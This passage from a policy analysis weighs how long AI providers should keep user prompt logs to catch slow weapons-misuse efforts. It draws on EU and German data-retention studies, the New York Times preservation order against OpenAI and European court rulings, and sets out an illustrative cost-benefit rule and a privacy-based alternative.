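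The other study concerns IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Internet companies reassign many of these numbers, so police who find an address need the company's record of which customer had it at the time. The BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, examined about 66,000 tips from 2022 about images of child sexual abuse. Most of these tips begin with automated reports from American platforms. The BKA's *Erforderliche Speicherfristen für IP-Adressen* (2023) calculates how many of the addresses would still have been on file under different retention periods. Keeping records for a week would have been enough for 76 percent of the cases, and keeping them for 26 days would have been enough for 90 percent.

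The table compares both studies with the model's base case. A dash means that the study gives no figure.

| Retention period | Efforts covered in the model (illustrative) | All EU requests, 2008 | EU internet requests, 2008 | German tips, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Under 1% | – | – | 76% |
| 26 days | 11% | – | – | 90% |
| 3 months | 50% | 67% | 56% | – |
| 6 months | 76% | 86% | 75% | – |
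| 1 year | 92% | 98% | 93% | – |

The EU figures for internet records closely match the model, but this is a coincidence. The model describes how long efforts last, whereas the EU figures describe how old records were when requested, which could be one day even for a plot that lasted two years.

The internet figures also vary widely by country and year. Britain made about three quarters of the 2008 requests, and only 35 percent of the records requested in the other countries were less than three months old. Half of the records Ireland requested in 2008 were between nine and twelve months old, but none were in 2009. A few large investigations could cause changes that large.

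Both studies probably understate the demand for old records, because police rarely ask for records they know have been deleted. Spain and Estonia reported no requests for records more than a year old, whereas in Poland such records made up nearly 10 percent of requests in 2009. Poland also had about two and a half times as many requests for records aged 21 to 24 months as for those aged 18 to 21 months, possibly because investigators hurried to get records before the companies deleted them. If so, some investigators would have wanted even older records.

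Ordinary crime accounts for most of these totals, and investigations of weapons efforts are likely to need older records. The European Commission reports that investigations of terrorism and organised crime tend to rely on older data, partly because the offences take a long time to plan. It adds that police usually request internet records later than phone records, because they often get the name that leads them to an internet address from a phone record. Police might request AI logs even later if they first learn about a suspect's chatbot account from a seized laptop.

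The German curve is steep because the platforms find the images automatically and report them within days, so it reflects the speed of reporting more than anything about the offenders. The BKA warns that the results do not carry over to crimes in which police learn of an address later or have to investigate to find it. It considers two to three weeks of storage usually enough even for terrorist threats, but usually too short for cybercrime, organised crime and complex abuse cases.

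That judgment about terrorism is less reassuring for AI logs. In an urgent threat, police may only need to find out who is behind a single recent address. But to work out what a suspect learned from a model over six months, investigators need many old requests as well as the account holder's identity.

The BKA also manually reviewed 1,000 cases from late 2021 and early 2022, when the large internet companies kept addresses for a week at most. Investigators could match the address to a customer in 41 percent of cases. About 34 percent of the addresses had expired, and another 24 percent were unusable for other reasons. One common reason was a missing port number, which is needed to distinguish customers who share an address.

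This is a real example of the cap. If the expired addresses had been unusable for those other reasons at the same rate as the rest, keeping them forever would have raised the success rate from 41 to about 63 percent. To raise it further, companies would also have to store port numbers. The BKA's president, Holger Münch, expects a three-month rule to raise the share of leads that identify a suspect from 75 to 95 percent, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. But that rule also covers port numbers, so longer storage would account for only part of the gain. The 75 percent also includes people police found through a phone number or an email address.

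A government bill to introduce such a rule was still pending in the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, on November 16, according to *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), a statement from Piratenpartei, which opposes the bill. Three months is more than three times as long as the 26 days that would have covered 90 percent of the BKA's cases. The government says that those cases are not representative and that the necessary period depends on when investigators learn of an address. In the model's terms, the government based the period on the delay rather than the length of the crime.

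## What longer retention costs and how to weigh it

Germany's three-month rule would cover only records of internet addresses. An AI provider's log contains what people wrote, so an extra month of it can do much more harm than an extra month of address records if the wrong people get access to it. Nearly all of that harm would fall on people who have nothing to do with weapons.

### What a longer log exposes

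Once a provider has logged for its full retention period, W, it deletes one old day of traffic for each new day it adds, so the amount it stores stays at its daily traffic multiplied by W. A service with ten million requests a day holds 300 million requests if it keeps them for thirty days and 3.65 billion if it keeps them for a year, so someone who copied the whole log would get about 12 times as many.

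Suppose the service has a 1 percent chance of such a theft each year and each stolen request does 50 cents of harm on average. The expected loss is then $50,000 a year for each day of logs kept, or $1.5 million a year for a thirty-day log and about $18 million a year for a one-year log.

The actual loss may not grow in proportion to retention time. An intruder who stays in the system for a month also collects new traffic, which reduces the ratio of data exposed under the two logs from 12 to less than seven. Older logs may also contain passwords that no longer work. But a year of one person's chats can reveal a pregnancy or a failing business that no single month would show. Long logs help catch slow misuse for the same reason.

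The logged text may also be getting more sensitive. Willing points out that an AI agent working across a company's systems can reach far more information than a chatbot that reads one customer service transcript. Exposing a day of agent logs could therefore do more damage than exposing a day of chat logs.

Longer retention would also let reviewers see more of what flagged users wrote. In the earlier illustrative model, detectors with 30-day and 180-day windows flag similar shares of innocent users, but a reviewer who opens a flagged account may find six times as much text in the longer log. The provider could show reviewers only the requests that caused the alarm, but they would then lose some of the context the longer log was meant to supply.

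Some people will also ask fewer questions if they know a company keeps the answers for a year. There seems to be no good measurement of this for AI, but research on telecom records offers a hint. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) describes an academic study of 11 EU countries from 2000 to 2019. Crime fell after governments made companies keep records, though only after at least a year, and apparently because people felt watched rather than because police made more arrests. If that is right, keeping logs longer might deter some misuse even if it doesn't help detect any. But people who feel watched may also avoid asking about an illness or an abusive partner. The study measured crime, so it can't show how large that effect is.

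Lost customers are a less regular cost. The banks and law firms that objected to Anthropic's rule in 2026 would not accept even thirty days, so a provider that already requires thirty has lost many of them. If it moved to ninety days, it would lose only the customers who accept thirty but not ninety, and no provider has published how many there are. If those customers switch to a provider that stores nothing, or run a model themselves, their traffic disappears from the log, so a longer period could reduce the share of misuse that the log covers.

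Stored text also attracts legal demands. A 2020 study for the European Commission, summarised by Mildebrath and González Vidal, found that police most often requested records up to a year old in countries with mandatory retention, and three to six months old in countries without it. Police seem to adjust their requests to what companies keep, so a provider with a year of logs should expect requests for old ones. Such requests would be welcome in a weapons inquiry, but people with different aims can go to court for the same logs.

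### The New York Times preservation order

In 2025 a copyright lawsuit forced OpenAI to keep text it had promised to delete. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build AI systems, and other news organisations joined the suit. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs because the answers might show how the system used their work.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who was handling the evidence, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, recalls asking at a January 22, 2025 conference whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and the many privacy laws that allow such deletions. The plaintiffs then renewed their request in a letter suggesting that OpenAI was deleting a significant number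 of conversations.

On May 13, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. The order applied even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. Wang noted that OpenAI had not said whether it would set the data aside without an order.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). It did not cover the version of ChatGPT for universities or ChatGPT Enterprise, and the court confirmed on May 27 that Enterprise was excluded. API customers with ZDR were also unaffected, because OpenAI did not store their text.

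Within days, Wang turned down OpenAI's request to narrow the order, according to the law firm Duane Morris' analysis, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. The district judge, Sidney Stein, also refused on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

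The two sides eventually agreed to end the preservation duty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on October 9, ended it as of September 26, after 136 days. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests originating in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving data from accounts associated with about 90 web domains that the plaintiffs had identified.

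OpenAI describes the remaining data as a limited set from April to September 2025. It begins in April probably because OpenAI still had about thirty days of deleted chats and API traffic when the order arrived in May. If OpenAI had kept a year of such logs, the order would have covered data going back to May 2024.

The plaintiffs also obtained some logs through orders separate from the preservation order. On January 5, 2026, Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself instead of producing all of it. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), Wang thought the plaintiffs' needs outweighed the remaining privacy risk because the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would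 remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted how the parties could use evidence. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predated its filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). OpenAI called the allegations false and accused the newspapers of trying to invade the privacy of people unrelated to the case. In August it denied violating a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). A ruling that could settle the case without a trial is not expected until 2027, according to The Standard's *NYT alleges Microsoft, OpenAI knew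 using news content was theft*. Some chats that users deleted in spring 2025 may therefore survive for two years or more.

Keeping this data did not help catch misuse, because OpenAI stored it in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations. For 136 days, OpenAI's users faced the privacy risks of indefinite retention without any of its safety benefit. A court can override a provider's retention period, and the longer that period is, the more text is already stored when it does.

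### The limits in European law

The GDPR sets no maximum number of days, but its storage limitation principle lets a company keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. The company must also be able to show that it complies. Preventing weapons attacks is a serious purpose, but a provider can't justify keeping logs for a year just by saying that they may prove useful, since that would justify keeping them forever.

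Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes changes that EU governments want to make to the GDPR. These concern matters such as pseudonymised data and the legal basis for developing AI, not storage periods. One would give companies more time to report a breach, which could make a large log slightly riskier for the people whose data it holds.

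The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has examined the limits on bulk retention in much more detail. Its rulings concern laws that force telecom companies to keep metadata, such as who contacted whom, when and from where. They do not directly govern an AI company that chooses to keep its own logs, but they would matter a great deal if a government required the company to keep them.

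In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court struck down the EU directive behind the 2008 request figures discussed earlier. According to *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026), the Court found that keeping everyone's records indiscriminately interfered disproportionately with privacy and data protection. It did not think the directive destroyed the essence of the right to privacy, partly because companies did not have to keep the content of messages. A law requiring AI companies to store prompts would lack that defence, because prompts are content.

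The Court ruled against British, French and Belgian surveillance laws in October 2020 (Fortune, 2020). Under the graduated system it has since settled on, governments may require indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to protect national security. To fight serious crime, they may require only targeted retention, for example of data from particular people or places. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, believes that a short retention period does not count as targeting. On that view, a law meant to fight serious crime that covered every user's logs would still be unlawful if it required keeping them for ninety days instead of a year.

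The 2020 rulings also cover automated searches. A government may require companies to analyse all their traffic and location data only to protect national security, and only for a limited time. The search criteria must be set in advance and must not be self-learning, and a person must check each positive result. A misuse classifier is a trained model, so a court would have to decide whether freezing it after training is enough to meet the rule on search criteria.

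The Court relaxed its position somewhat on April 30, 2024, in a case about French copyright enforcement. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) notes that the Court sat as a full court, which it does only for exceptionally important cases. It allowed general retention of internet addresses even for investigating ordinary crime, provided that companies store different kinds of data strictly separately so that nobody can combine them into a picture of someone's private life.

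The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, holds that this reasoning cannot justify keeping more revealing data, such as locations. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, disagrees, and in September 2026 he proposed extending the reasoning to all traffic and location data, according to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). But he also found that a Belgian law went too far. That law requires telecom companies to keep user data for 12 months, according to MLex's *Belgian data law must have strict conditions to protect privacy* (2026). His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

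AI providers would find it hard to store different kinds of personal data in prompts separately. A telecom company can store addresses apart from locations, but a single prompt may contain someone's name, illness and employer.

### Proposals for new EU rules

EU countries have very different rules. Estonia and Poland require telecom companies to keep records for 12 months, while Austria and Slovenia impose no general duty to keep them. In Italy, companies in effect keep traffic data for six years for investigations of terrorism and organised crime. Italy's highest criminal court has accepted this as proportionate, although the country's data protection authority objected.

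The European Commission (2025) promised to assess the case for new EU-wide rules. It hoped to finish the assessment in early 2026 and perhaps propose a law by mid-year, but González Vidal and Mildebrath reported in July that it had not published the results. They also thought a proposal had become less certain because at least one influential country had reservations. Most governments favour a retention period of about a year and no less than six months. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, told the Commission that general and indiscriminate retention is incompatible with EU law.

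The plans concern metadata, so they probably would not make AI companies store prompts. The main alternative, quick freeze, is more relevant to those companies. Under quick freeze, the authorities order a company to preserve a suspect's data once there is a reason to, and the company keeps deleting everyone else's. Germany's bill would create such orders for traffic data alongside its three-month storage rule for IP addresses, according to the Bundestag's *Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). The Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026) reports that experts at a hearing in October sharply disagreed about storing the addresses. The Piratenpartei wants quick freeze instead of address storage.

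An AI provider could do the same by suspending deletion on an account after a serious flag or a police request. This would have almost no effect on ordinary users. But it preserves only logs that still exist, and two EU law enforcement agencies warn that telecom companies routinely delete traffic data before requests arrive.

### What a provider would have to show

A provider that wants to keep logs for longer should be able to identify harm it failed to prevent because its current retention period was too short. The best evidence would be cases in which it searched for a known misuser's earlier requests and found that it had deleted them. It should also explain why less intrusive measures would not have worked, such as keeping only scores, freezing flagged accounts or letting customers hold the text. If keeping logs for longer would help only with people who have special access to dangerous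 biology, the provider should do so only for them.

In the Belgian case, Szpunar objected that the law let companies decide which data they needed and extend the retention period themselves. AI companies' terms often similarly allow them to keep data for longer when "reasonably necessary". These terms are private contracts, not laws, but users have just as much trouble working out how long their text will be kept. A provider could fix this by naming the events that extend storage and setting a final deletion date for each.

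The case for telecom retention never met a high standard of evidence. In the 2020 study for the Commission, law enforcement bodies could not provide reliable figures on how often retained records were decisive. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court from the CJEU, said in 2024 that such records could be considerably important to police, but acknowledged that no empirical data had shown this. AI companies should have to provide better evidence, because they would be keeping people's words and already have the case files needed to measure the benefit.

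### Comparing the benefit with the cost

A simple rule can organise that evidence. A provider should extend its retention period from W1 to W2 days if

n · r · q · H · [F(W2) − F(W1)] > c · (W2 − W1).

Here n is the number of slow weapons efforts a year that use the provider's models, r is the share of them that the provider logs and can link to one person, and q is the chance that the provider recognises and stops an effort it can see in full. H is the harm averted by each effort stopped. F(W) is the share of efforts that a log of W days covers completely, estimated in the earlier model, and c is the yearly cost of each extra day of logs. The left side is the expected yearly benefit of the extension, and the right side is its yearly cost.

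The next table uses only illustrative numbers. It is based on one effort a year, a 56 percent chance that the provider can log and link it, a 25 percent chance of stopping it if all of it is visible, and $1 billion of harm averted if it is stopped. Each extra day of retention costs $250,000 a year. Of that, $50,000 is the expected loss from theft calculated earlier, and the rest covers legal demands, reviewers and lost customers.

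| Extension (illustrative) | Coverage gained per 30 days added | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Value of H needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 90 days | 18 points | $51 million | $15 million | $290 million |
| 90 to 180 days | 8.5 points | $36 million | $23 million | $630 million |
| 180 to 365 days | 2.6 points | $23 million | $46 million | $2 billion |
| 365 to 730 days | 0.5 points | $9 million | $91 million | $10 billion |

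With these inputs, the provider should keep logs for 180 days and no longer, but the answer depends heavily on the inputs. If there were one effort every ten years instead of one a year, the first extension would have a benefit of $5 million a year and cost $15 million, so the provider should stay at 30 days. If each effort threatened $20 billion of harm, even the extension to two years would be worth it.

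Only the product of n and H matters, so very different beliefs can give the same result. Someone who expects one effort every thousand years, with $1 trillion of harm, should choose the same 180 days as someone who expects one a year, with $1 billion of harm. If the first person changed the estimate to one effort every ten thousand years, the retention period would drop to 30 days. No evidence could distinguish between those two rates, so for catastrophic weapons the retention period depends mainly on a guess about a very rare event.

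The rule is more reliable for comparing one extension with another, because the returns diminish quickly. Anyone arguing for two years of retention has to assume that misuse would cause much more harm, or that misuse efforts last much longer, than someone arguing for ninety days.

If efforts last much longer, a provider applying the rule should compare every candidate period with the current one, because testing one small extension at a time can make it stop too early. Suppose the median effort lasts a year instead of ninety days, H is $1.2 billion and everything else stays the same. Extending the log from 30 to 90 days would then cost more than it gained, because so few efforts would fit in ninety days. But extending it directly from 30 to 180 days would gain $39 million and cost $38 million.

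The rule also ignores any benefit from partial coverage and treats r as fixed, although customers may leave as W grows. It assumes that the provider recognises long and short efforts equally often once it can see them, but the earlier results on false alarms give some reason to doubt this.

### A fixed limit instead of a price

Many people would reject this calculation, even with good numbers, because it treats privacy as something that can be outweighed. The users whose chats leak are not the people the log protects, and nobody asked them to accept the trade. A large enough H would also justify keeping everything about everyone forever, and the same argument would apply to phone calls and private letters. European courts instead ask whether an interference with privacy is strictly necessary and proportionate, and some interferences fail that test however large the promised benefit.

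The alternative is to set a retention limit on rights grounds first, then catch as much misuse as possible within it. In the same notation, a provider would choose W to maximise r · q · F(W), with W no greater than the limit. Keeping logs longer never reduces coverage, so the provider would keep them for the full period allowed and put its remaining effort into raising r and q. With a ninety-day limit, for example, raising the share it can log and link from 56 to 64 percent would add 4 percentage points of complete coverage without storing any conversation for longer. A second limit could cap the share of innocent users whose chats a person may read.

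This approach doesn't require anyone to guess n or H, so a surprising estimate of either cannot suddenly remove everyone's protection. It also gives users a promise they can understand.

The weakness of a limit is that somebody still has to choose it, and the law does not specify one. Germany's government proposes three months for internet addresses while Italian courts accept six years for phone and internet traffic data, and both claim to respect the same rights. A regulator who picks ninety days rather than a year is also judging how much safety the extra nine months would add, only less openly. Regulators can combine the two methods by using the rule to test whether an extension has any plausible benefit and the limit to block extensions that rest entirely on an enormous H. The limit should not then entitle providers to keep logs for the full period, since the GDPR would still require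 earlier deletion if the last few weeks of logs turned out to be useless.

### Figures that providers could publish

A provider could estimate most of the terms in the rule from its own records and publish the results without naming users or describing its detectors.

| Term | What to publish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| n, efforts a year | Confirmed slow efforts, and how many of them each detection method found | Leaves out efforts that every method missed |
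| F, lengths of efforts | First and last relevant request in each case, and the oldest text still readable | Deletion cuts long cases short |
| r, share logged and linkable | Share of traffic with stored text, and share with a label for each end user | Misusers may avoid logging more than others do |
| q, chance of stopping a visible effort | Share of planted test efforts that staff recognised, for each length of log | Testers may not behave like real offenders |
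| H, harm averted | The range assumed, and who estimated it | No provider can measure it |
| c, cost of each extra day | Thefts of logs, legal demands, innocent users' chats read by staff, and customers who refused the terms | Breaches are too rare to give a stable rate |

The overlap between detection methods gives a rough idea of how many efforts went unseen. Suppose a classifier finds 12 efforts and outside tips independently lead to 10, including six that the classifier also found. The tips led to half of the classifier's cases, so they probably led to about half of all cases, which suggests a total of about 20. The two methods found 16 between them, so about four would have escaped both. The estimate will be too low if careful people tend to evade every method, as they probably do.

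To measure q, a provider could write harmless stand-ins for slow efforts, insert them into a copy of its logs with dates spread over a year, and count how many its staff find with 30, 90, 180 and 365 days of text. This would take weeks instead of a year because the dates can be artificial, and it would directly test whether longer logs help the staff.

The easiest figure to collect is how often a provider searches for a known misuser's past requests and finds that the text it needs has been deleted. For each search, the provider could record how far back it wanted to look and how far back the text went. This count would still understate how often deletion removes relevant requests, because some misusers will have started earlier than anyone suspects. But a provider would have a weak case for longer logs if only two of a hundred searches ran out of text, and a strong case if sixty did.
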